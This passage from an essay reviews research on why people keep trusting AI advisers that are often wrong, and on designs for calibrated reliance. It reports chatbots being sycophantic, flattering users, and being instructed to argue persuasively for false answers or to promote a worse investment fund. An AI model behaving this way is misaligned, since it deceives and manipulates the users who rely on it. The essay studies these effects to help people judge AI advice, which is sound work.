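3. The same causes affect people who use AI.
4. Users will therefore fail to discount what AI systems tell them.

The claim that audiences keep trusting sources with known records of dishonesty is only partly true. Trump's supporters mostly kept supporting him after a fact-check, but they also stopped believing many of his false claims. The weight-guessing experiment is better evidence of continued reliance, because participants still listened to advisers who had been wrong five times in a row. However, they had no particular reason to think those advisers were dishonest.

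The explanations also apply to different kinds of trust. A programmer might keep paying for a chatbot because it writes good code but never believe what it says about history. Continued use is a form of support, but it does not show that people are following wrong advice.

### Which causes carry over

Group loyalty to chatbots is mostly weak, because few people see a chatbot as a member of their party or community. One exception came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model and so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

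A source that agrees with people may gain some of the trust they would give a loyal one. In the "blaps" experiment, computer programs presented as people gained influence simply by agreeing with participants about politics. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with users of every party.

Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a chatbot is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the answer is about 95% likely to be right. Now suppose the chatbot becomes sycophantic and adopts the user's answer in half the cases where it would have disagreed. Its accuracy falls to 80%, and the chance that an answer they agree on is right falls to about 80% too. But the chatbot now agrees with the user 83% of the time instead of 66%. A user who judges sources by how often they agree with her, as Jane did with her newspapers, would think the chatbot had improved.

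Approval of a source's lies explains trust in AI systems less well than trust in politicians. A chatbot has no political career to sacrifice by offending the establishment, and a lawyer has no reason to approve when it invents a court case. Approval could still matter when a political campaign runs the chatbot, since supporters might excuse its exaggerations as they would the candidate's.

Perceived competence is also a strong reason people trust AI systems, partly because the competence is real. A user who has just seen a model fix a difficult program has good evidence of its ability, but not that it will admit ignorance about something else. As Mirsky and colleagues note, AI systems can also express confidence and warmth whether or not they have shown any competence. A conversation containing 20 specific facts sounds like one with an expert, even if six of the facts are wrong.

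Users also often get no feedback on whether an answer is right. They tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they are poorly placed to spot errors, and checking takes time. If checking a claim takes two minutes, checking all 22 claims from the most persuasive system would take 44 minutes, nearly five times as long as the average conversation. Users soon find out if a program crashes or a train doesn't exist, but they may not notice that a program lacks its safety monitor, because it can run perfectly well without it.

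People probably keep trusting AI systems partly because they forget warnings, although the evidence for this comes from studies of human sources. Chatbots commonly carry a general notice that they can make mistakes. The notice leaves people to work out which claims to doubt, as did the late descriptions of sources in the waterworks experiment. It also disappears when someone copies an answer into an email or a report, and the next reader may not know that an AI system wrote the answer.

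Competence and missing feedback therefore provide most of the support for the argument, and neither requires users to be loyal or irrational. They also suggest a weaker conclusion than the argument's last step. Users may well try to discount what AI systems tell them, but have too little information to know which answers to discount and by how much. Experiments in which an AI adviser is often wrong could test whether users manage even a rough discount.

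### How an AI system's record differs from a politician's

A politician's record belongs to one person, but a developer can replace the model behind a familiar product. Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The second model in the table above guessed nearly three times as often as the first, although Google announced it only about two weeks after opening the first to paying users (Huxiu, *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负*, 2026). A new model can also hallucinate less than the one it replaces. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm removed the easiest questions from its test in October, so the September figures are not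 directly comparable with later ones.

After an AI system is updated, users should be less sure of what its past record, good or bad, shows about its reliability. In the earlier example, someone who had seen a source make ten true claims and one false one was about 98.6% confident that it was reliable. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an update has changed the system so much that its record is no longer informative, in which case confidence should return to 50%. The user should now be 84% confident. For someone who was only 17% confident after a single proven falsehood, confidence should rise to 27%. Giving an updated chatbot another chance can therefore be reasonable, for a reason that does not apply to a politician who has not changed.

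An AI system's accuracy also varies by subject. The same is true of people, but listeners can often guess where a person will be unreliable. A buyer knows why a used-car dealer might lie about his own cars. An AI system's errors may have no motive that would help users predict them, and the subjects on which it is unreliable can change between versions. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A user who had heard only that the new version was better would have had no reason to be more careful with those questions.

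One AI system can advise very many people, so they can all receive the same wrong answer. If 1,000 people each consult a different adviser who is right 90% of the time, about 100 of them will get a wrong answer to any given question, and they can discover the error by comparing answers with the others. If they all consult one system that is right 90% of the time and always gives the same answer, everyone will be wrong on about one question in ten. The average accuracy is the same, but comparing answers no longer reveals the errors. In practice, a chatbot's answers vary somewhat between conversations, so its users don't all get the same errors.

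The same scale makes it worthwhile to build a proper record of a model's reliability. Testers can put 3,000 questions to an AI model on the day it comes out and publish how often it makes up an answer, which nobody can do with a politician. A developer who fixes a fault can also fix it for every user at once.

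## Whether users discount AI advisers that are often wrong

Users can discount a bad AI adviser only if they have some way of knowing it is bad. Experimenters have studied people who knew nothing about an adviser's record, people who had only a general warning, and people who saw each error as it happened. Seeing the errors made the clearest difference, but many people who saw them still followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

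### Users who know nothing about the record

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few people write about such details online, so language models tend to make up an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six of these questions and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong about these films, but participants had not seen its record.

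In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved answers and found rates of 44% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries often do in search engines.

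| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it. The AI must therefore have replaced some answers they would have got right by themselves, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

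Paid participants consulted the AI less often than unpaid participants. In experiment 2, they consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants. In experiment 3, the averages were 4.5 and 5.3. Paid participants were also more accurate in all three experiments, but still much less accurate than people without AI.

With equal gains and losses, answering pays only when an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At the rates in the table, paid participants in experiment 2 would lose an average of about 38 cents over six questions with AI and about 8 cents without it. Anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

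But the participants with AI thought their answers were probably right. Paid participants rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 with AI and 37.7 without it, and unpaid participants rated theirs at 75.9 and 29.6. If 73.5 means roughly a 74% chance of being right, it made sense for them to answer, and their mistake was to believe the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the AI's answers cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that. Someone who has found AI right about most things has good reason to believe it about a film. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong, and when they tried three more advanced models, all three got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept an AI's answer by default, not how they treat an AI they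 know to be unreliable.

Experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) address that question more directly. Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for letting an AI's answer override one's own judgement. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, they secretly varied how accurate the AI was. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. But the experiments did not measure whether people would decline to answer.

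AI advice does not always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which a computer's recommendation disagreed with their own judgement. Advice that seemed to come from AI was linked to lower confidence, especially among people who rejected it. The film participants may have reacted differently because most of them had no firm answer of their own, so the AI's answer could reassure them instead of contradicting a judgement they had already made.

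### Users who have only a general warning

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to an AI adviser over several conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants answered about half the questions correctly, which is no better than guessing.

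Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. It argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, in two with others, and in none with the rest. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant.

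All participants first read that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically about what it said. Some also learned the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The table shows how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1, feedback | Experiment 2, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback | Experiment 3, no feedback |
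|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The 10-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. The warning did not help participants tell a good adviser from a bad one. Because every participant read it, the experiments cannot show whether it made people more careful.

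The high figures in experiment 2 are not unreasonable in themselves. Participants had been very unsure about the fifth question. Their average confidence was 23% on a scale where the researchers treated zero as a pure guess. That corresponds to being about 60% sure of their answer, and someone who is 60% sure should usually follow an adviser she expects to be right two-thirds of the time.

The adviser had a harder task in Experiment 3. The fifth question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the adviser always had to argue for a false answer. Without feedback, it still changed the minds of more than 40% of participants. They may have had some reason to doubt themselves, because the questions were tricky. Across the experiments, about 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

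People without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. When the adviser disagreed with them during the first four conversations of experiment 2, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-wrong adviser as having made more incorrect statements (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one). But they followed both equally in the fifth conversation. As in the waterworks experiment, they seem to have judged individual claims without applying what they learned to the source. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

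The design also removed a clue that people often use, how often an adviser agrees with them. Each participant had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, so an always-right adviser and an always-wrong one each agreed with them twice. Anyone who judged the adviser by agreement, as Jane judged her newspapers, would have thought the two equally good. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a subject well would disagree with a bad adviser more often than with a good one, and might notice sooner that its advice was bad.

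A more specific warning may not help either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell from 64% to 34%, according to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), which puts the number of participants at 3,700.

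Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice, but it influenced them as much as it influenced the others. Disclosure sometimes backfires with human advisers, but it did not here. Participants could have chosen well without knowing anything about the bank's honesty, by comparing the funds themselves.

### Users who see each error

Feedback made a large difference. In experiment 1, when participants disagreed with an always-wrong adviser, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. For an always-right adviser, the rate rose from 80% to 95%. People can therefore learn how good an AI adviser is within a few conversations if they find out the correct answer each time.

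Yet the always-wrong adviser won over more than 61% of participants in the fifth conversation. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance, because participants were so unsure of the fifth question. Their uncertainty also helps explain why the adviser did better in the fifth conversation than in the fourth, which was about a question they had been very sure of.

Participants should have discounted the adviser more after four errors in a row. In Olsson's model, a listener who starts out expecting a source to be right 67% of the time would expect only 29% after four proven falsehoods. If she is 60% sure of her own answer and this source contradicts her, her confidence in that answer should rise to 79%, because she should treat the source as a liar and its answer as evidence for the opposite. Most participants adopted the adviser's answer instead.

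Following the adviser did participants little harm on average. Their accuracy was 51% before the fifth conversation and 47% after it. The researchers had set every adviser in experiment 1 to argue for the correct answer to the fifth question about half the time, whatever its record. Participants could not have known this, so it does not make their trust any more reasonable.

Participants discounted the always-wrong adviser much more in experiment 3, where they were confident of their answer to the fifth question. It persuaded 21% of those who had seen its errors, which was not reliably more than chance. Knowing an adviser's bad record therefore protects people who are already sure of the answer, but it is less protective when they are unsure and most likely to ask for advice.

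People also keep relying on sources other than AI after repeated errors, as the weight-guessing experiment showed. Participants in that experiment could win more by guessing accurately, while those who talked to GPT-4.5 earned nothing extra for being right. Paying the GPT-4.5 group for accuracy might have made them more careful, as it did with the film questions.

The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues also had a narrow sample, since all 671 participants were psychology undergraduates at one American university. In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online and again found that feedback helped people tell better AI advisers from worse ones, but they had no comparison group without feedback.

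Feedback in ordinary life is usually less clear than a message giving the correct answer, and it can mislead. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than the professional's, but less so when they could see how their investments were doing along the way. Those interim results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations.

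If each investment an adviser recommends has a 60% chance of making money, which is better than the alternatives, there is still about a 32% chance that most of the first five will lose money. A client who judges the adviser by those five results would reject good advice. To learn how reliable an adviser is, people need either feedback on whether the advice was sound or a large number of results.

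### Human advisers and one-line hints

Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment tested whether people treat AI advisers differently from human ones. Some participants played the adviser, and the others talked to either one of them or GPT-5, knowing only that they had "an advisor". Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI. Everyone who received advice also received feedback.

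Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. In the first conversation, the AI already persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. Trust in the AI therefore began high and fell if the AI made mistakes.

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

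Human advisers may have undermined their good records with bad explanations. Even when they had to argue for the correct answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". A participant who hears a bad argument for an answer that turns out to be right may think the adviser was lucky. People may also expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, which would make its record seem a better guide to its future performance.

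The third experiment tested the AI's answers without its arguments. Instead of having a conversation, some participants saw a single line from "the LLM Assistant" giving an answer labelled correct. In the fifth round, these hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%.

Feedback had much the same effect on hints. Among people who received it, always-right hints persuaded 25% and always-wrong hints persuaded 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People seem to have learned whether the AI's answers were reliable, even without talking to it. But the ability to argue made a large difference. With feedback, an always-wrong adviser that could talk persuaded 21% of people, almost as many as an always-right hint.

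### A weak advantage for the truth

Users might not need to know an adviser's record if false answers were harder to defend than true ones. Jones and colleagues found that true answers did have an advantage, but its size depended on how confident participants were. People who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer, but people who were unsure were about as easy to lead away from the truth as towards it. Combining all four experiments, the researchers estimated that an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than one arguing for a false answer when the participant was 90% confident in the opposite answer, but only about one point more persuasive when the participant was 50% confident.

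The advantage also depended on discussion. In the third experiment, among people without feedback, conversations during the first four rounds persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with the AI when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. Talking seems to have exposed weaknesses in the false answers. The true answers were not simply more plausible, since hints persuaded 25% when the answer was true and 32% when it was false.

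The AI conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it had to defend a true one. It conceded most often, 54% of the time, on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. It had to argue that the starter would reach half its final size on day five, although the correct answer is day nine. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment, partly because the researchers had removed this question and others like it.

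Arguing for the truth helped human advisers more than it helped GPT-5. In the fifth conversation of that experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of participants when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 persuaded 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier. People may find it hard to argue convincingly for something they think is false, and listeners who have learned to rely on that difficulty to spot falsehoods will get less help from it when the speaker is an AI.

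### Flattery and careful thinking

The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that went with successful persuasion, and flattery stood out. When the AI flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about 1.5 times as high. If the AI persuaded 70% of these participants without flattery, that would correspond to about 78% with it. The link was even stronger when the flattery came in the AI's opening message.

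This does not prove that flattery changed people's minds, because the AI may have praised those who already seemed likely to agree. Flattery is also not essential, because GPT-5 was very persuasive despite flattering participants in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Misleading statements were also associated with successful persuasion, although the people and AI models that labelled the conversations often disagreed about what was misleading.

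People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the AI. Those who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no better at it, although they got more of the original questions right. Being willing to check each step of a fluent argument may be more useful against it than general knowledge of the subject.

### Mistakes and deliberate deception

People who had seen an adviser's errors could tell that it was unreliable but not why. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers. For the always-wrong adviser, the average ratings out of 7 were 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for being told to argue for wrong answers. In fact, the researchers had told it to do so, and it could have answered the questions correctly otherwise.

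As with politicians, participants could not tell from the words alone whether the AI was mistaken or deceiving them, but error and deception call for different precautions. Someone who thinks a shopping assistant is merely ignorant about headphones may still trust it about laptops. If its owner has told it to promote the most profitable products, she should distrust it about both. A user who mistakes deception for error may therefore be cautious about the wrong things.

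### What people say about AI and what they do

In the first experiment, participants' stated trust in the always-wrong adviser reflected its record better than their behavior did. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it.

Disliking AI does not seem to protect people from its influence either. In three investment experiments by Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, a negative attitude towards AI did not reduce its influence on people's decisions, according to pressetext's *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*. The experiments had 1,250 participants in total, according to Antipov's *Ненавидите нейросети?* (2026). Ракурс's *Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые* reports that people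 thought the advice was useful, and that this outweighed their dislike.

In earlier work, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 716 people across two experiments what kind of adviser they preferred. The participants then played an investment game for money over 32 or 26 rounds, receiving either human or AI advice in each round. This let the researchers compare people's stated preferences with how far they used the advice.

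People can dislike AI and still be influenced by it without being inconsistent. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British survey said they deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. Someone can object to what a company does with her data and still think its chatbot gives good advice about shares. Her dislike may make her consult it less often, but it gives her no reason to ignore its answers when she does.

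*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* found a similar split. When participants could choose an adviser, most picked the financial professional over ChatGPT. But people who received ChatGPT's recommendations followed them more and were more satisfied with them. Participants seem to have been unsure what AI could do until they saw its advice.

The trust people report in an AI can also exaggerate its influence on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) asked people to decide how much to donate after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A donation depends largely on a person's values, so even a trusted adviser may have little to add. Surveys of trust can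 overstate or understate an AI's influence, so they are a poor substitute for observing what people do.

### Why people also avoid good algorithms

Researchers used to worry more that people would trust algorithms too little than too much. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

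Later studies often found something different. In experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people when estimating weights or predicting the popularity of songs (described in Tse, 2024). Logg and colleagues called this "algorithm appreciation", and suggested that earlier studies may have detected a general preference for one's own judgement over anyone else's advice.

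Recent studies also found little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues found that people showed appreciation when they received advice from an algorithm, or from an algorithm and a human combined. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour those by humans.

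Experience can reduce people's aversion to algorithms. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked people to predict over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants could use a computer program that was right 70% of the time, which was usually better than their own intuitive forecasts. With feedback after every round and money at stake, they became better at judging their own ability and less averse to the program. Feedback can therefore increase reliance on a good adviser as well as reduce reliance on a bad one.

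Algorithm aversion and over-reliance can both come from reacting to an adviser's errors without comparing the adviser with the alternative. Suppose people's own answers are right 55% of the time, and that after seeing several errors they follow an adviser 60% of the time instead of 90%. If the adviser is a program that is right 80% of the time, they will be right about 70% of the time, when they could have been right 80% of the time by always following it. If the adviser is always wrong, they will be right only 22% of the time, when they could have been right 55% of the time by ignoring it. An observer would see algorithm aversion in the first case and over-reliance in the second, although people reacted to the errors in the same way.

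Whether an adviser argues for its advice probably matters too. The algorithms in the older studies typically gave a forecast without defending it, much like the one-line hints, whereas a chatbot can explain away a doubt as soon as the user raises it. Someone who would abandon a forecasting program after a few bad predictions may therefore give a chatbot with the same record another chance.

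## Designing AI systems for calibrated reliance

Making people trust an AI system less does not necessarily help them, because they may reject its good advice along with the bad. Researchers who test a design therefore have to measure both how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

### Measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), compare people's answers before and after they see the advice, counting only the cases in which the first answer differs from it. They then calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

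RAIR = wrong first answers that people changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

RSR = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues set a lower bar. They call reliance appropriate if people with the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. Suppose that, on a set of yes-or-no questions, only the AI is right in *C* cases and only the person is right in *I* cases. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, they do better than the AI alone when

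RSR × *I* > (1 − RAIR) × *C*.

The left side is the number of right answers people keep by resisting bad advice, and the right side is the number they miss by ignoring good advice. By the same reasoning, people do better with the AI than without it when RAIR × *C* > (1 − RSR) × *I*.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue against judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right, since people can only act on how likely it seemed. They define a person's reliance level as how often she follows the AI when the two disagree. They compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

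A person can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, or by following it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. To separate the two, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as that person does. Reliance loss is the gap between the ideal score and this benchmark, and discrimination loss is the gap between the benchmark and the person's actual score.

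Suppose users and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 questions about history and 15 of the 50 about local law. Users don't know about this difference and follow the AI 80% of the time on both subjects. After the developer adds a notice that the AI often makes mistakes, they follow it only 50% of the time on both.

| | Before the notice | After the notice |
|---|---|---|
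| Right advice followed, out of 60 | 48 (RAIR 80%) | 30 (RAIR 50%) |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 40 | 32 (RSR 20%) | 20 (RSR 50%) |
| Right final answers, out of 100 | 56 | 50 |
| Best possible score at this reliance level | 68 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 12 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 30 |

The notice reduced over-reliance by more than a third, but it also made users less accurate. An ideal user would follow the AI on every history question and no law question, which gives 80 right answers. That is half the questions, so after the notice, users follow the AI exactly as often as they should. Their mistake is to choose those questions at random. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal user's advantage over the better of always or never following the AI, which is 20 answers here.)

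Explaining an AI's advice can make people rely more on all of it, including the wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If the AI is usually right, following all its advice more often can still raise the appropriate reliance score. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar trade-off. With explanations that included examples, people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one more often than with explanations that only listed important features. However, they kept a right answer against wrong AI advice less often than with no explanation at all.

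Schemmer and colleagues got more encouraging results when they asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people who were initially wrong switched to its correct answer 39% of the time, up from 30% without highlighting (RAIR). When the AI was wrong, people who were initially right kept their answer 69% of the time, compared with 72% without highlighting (RSR), a difference that could be due to chance. But participants still did not do significantly better with the AI than alone.

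Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people had followed the AI too often, but that this made their decisions only slightly worse. Following it on the wrong questions did far more harm. A good design should therefore help people tell when to follow the AI, and merely making them more or less trusting is unlikely to achieve that. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* also warns that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

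### Track records by subject and version

Showing people the right answer after each piece of advice helps them learn how good the advice is, but most users never get such feedback. Developers could instead show them the AI's test results. In another experiment with hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who saw the AI's accuracy did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the first group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is weak evidence that seeing the accuracy figure helped people learn when to reject advice, because the AI was so much better than they were that they should nearly always have followed it.

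People also seem to give more weight to an AI's observed accuracy than to its stated confidence when deciding whether to accept its advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin with this result.

When an AI's accuracy varies by subject, users need a separate figure for each subject. In the example above, a user who knew only that the AI was right in 60% of disagreements would do best to always follow it, and would get 60 answers right. A user who saw separate figures for history and law could get 80.

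Splitting an AI's record by subject leaves fewer test questions for each one. If the AI gets 180 out of 200 questions right, its true accuracy is probably between 85% and 93%. If it gets 18 out of 20 right, the range is about 70% to 97%. A useful display would therefore show the number of questions behind each figure, the version tested and the test date. After an update, it should label the existing results as old until someone repeats the tests.

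The test questions must also resemble what users ask. An AI that passes a medical exam may still misread a patient's blood test. Mirsky and colleagues likewise suggest basing an AI's stated confidence in a task on its demonstrated performance at that task. This takes a lot of testing, and a developer who chooses which subjects to display can leave out those where the AI does poorly.

### Showing the AI's uncertainty

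A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these are often a fair guide to whether its chosen answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information is lost when users see only the text, as they normally do. Three models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, answered multiple-choice or trivia questions and explained their answers. Participants read the explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

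In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to begin with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and participants adjusted their estimates accordingly. Participants also trusted longer explanations more, although the length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, participants were better at telling which answers were right, and their confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy. According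 to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers concluded that developers could train models to give explanations that help users judge uncertainty.

But better wording did not improve the participants' own answers. On multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%.

Following an AI's answer can make sense even after a warning that it is doubtful, because the warning does not reveal the right answer. If an AI's answer to a four-option question is 40% likely to be right, the other options are each only 20% likely on average, so someone who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the AI's answer. The warning becomes useful if that person can look the answer up, ask an expert or decline to answer.

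A newer experiment suggests that showing uncertainty in more detail can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, another saw a score for each reasoning step, a third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

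The shaded words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each reasoning step also led people to search the internet less and open fewer links, as if the answers had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The shading may have misled people because a word's probability depends partly on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing, and a false claim can consist entirely of predictable words.

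A model's stated uncertainty can be wrong. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty 14% of the time when answering in words and 80% of the time when giving a numerical score. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models translate probabilities into words consistently but inaccurately. Developers should therefore check stated confidence against results before showing it to users. General hedging is no substitute for this check. In research described by *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy, as the notice in the example did.

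### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested similar steps, called cognitive forcing functions, with AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

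Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines these last three groups.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Think-first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Identified it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
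| Adopted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The think-first steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without it. The steps also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 67% of the time with a think-first step and 72% without one, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Participants also found the system more complex with these steps. Those who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

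Later studies suggest that the kind of thinking users are asked to do matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task along with its draft. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the task more demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. However, participants found the question about changing a step more helpful, so a company that relied on customer feedback to choose between the two would probably pick the less effective one.

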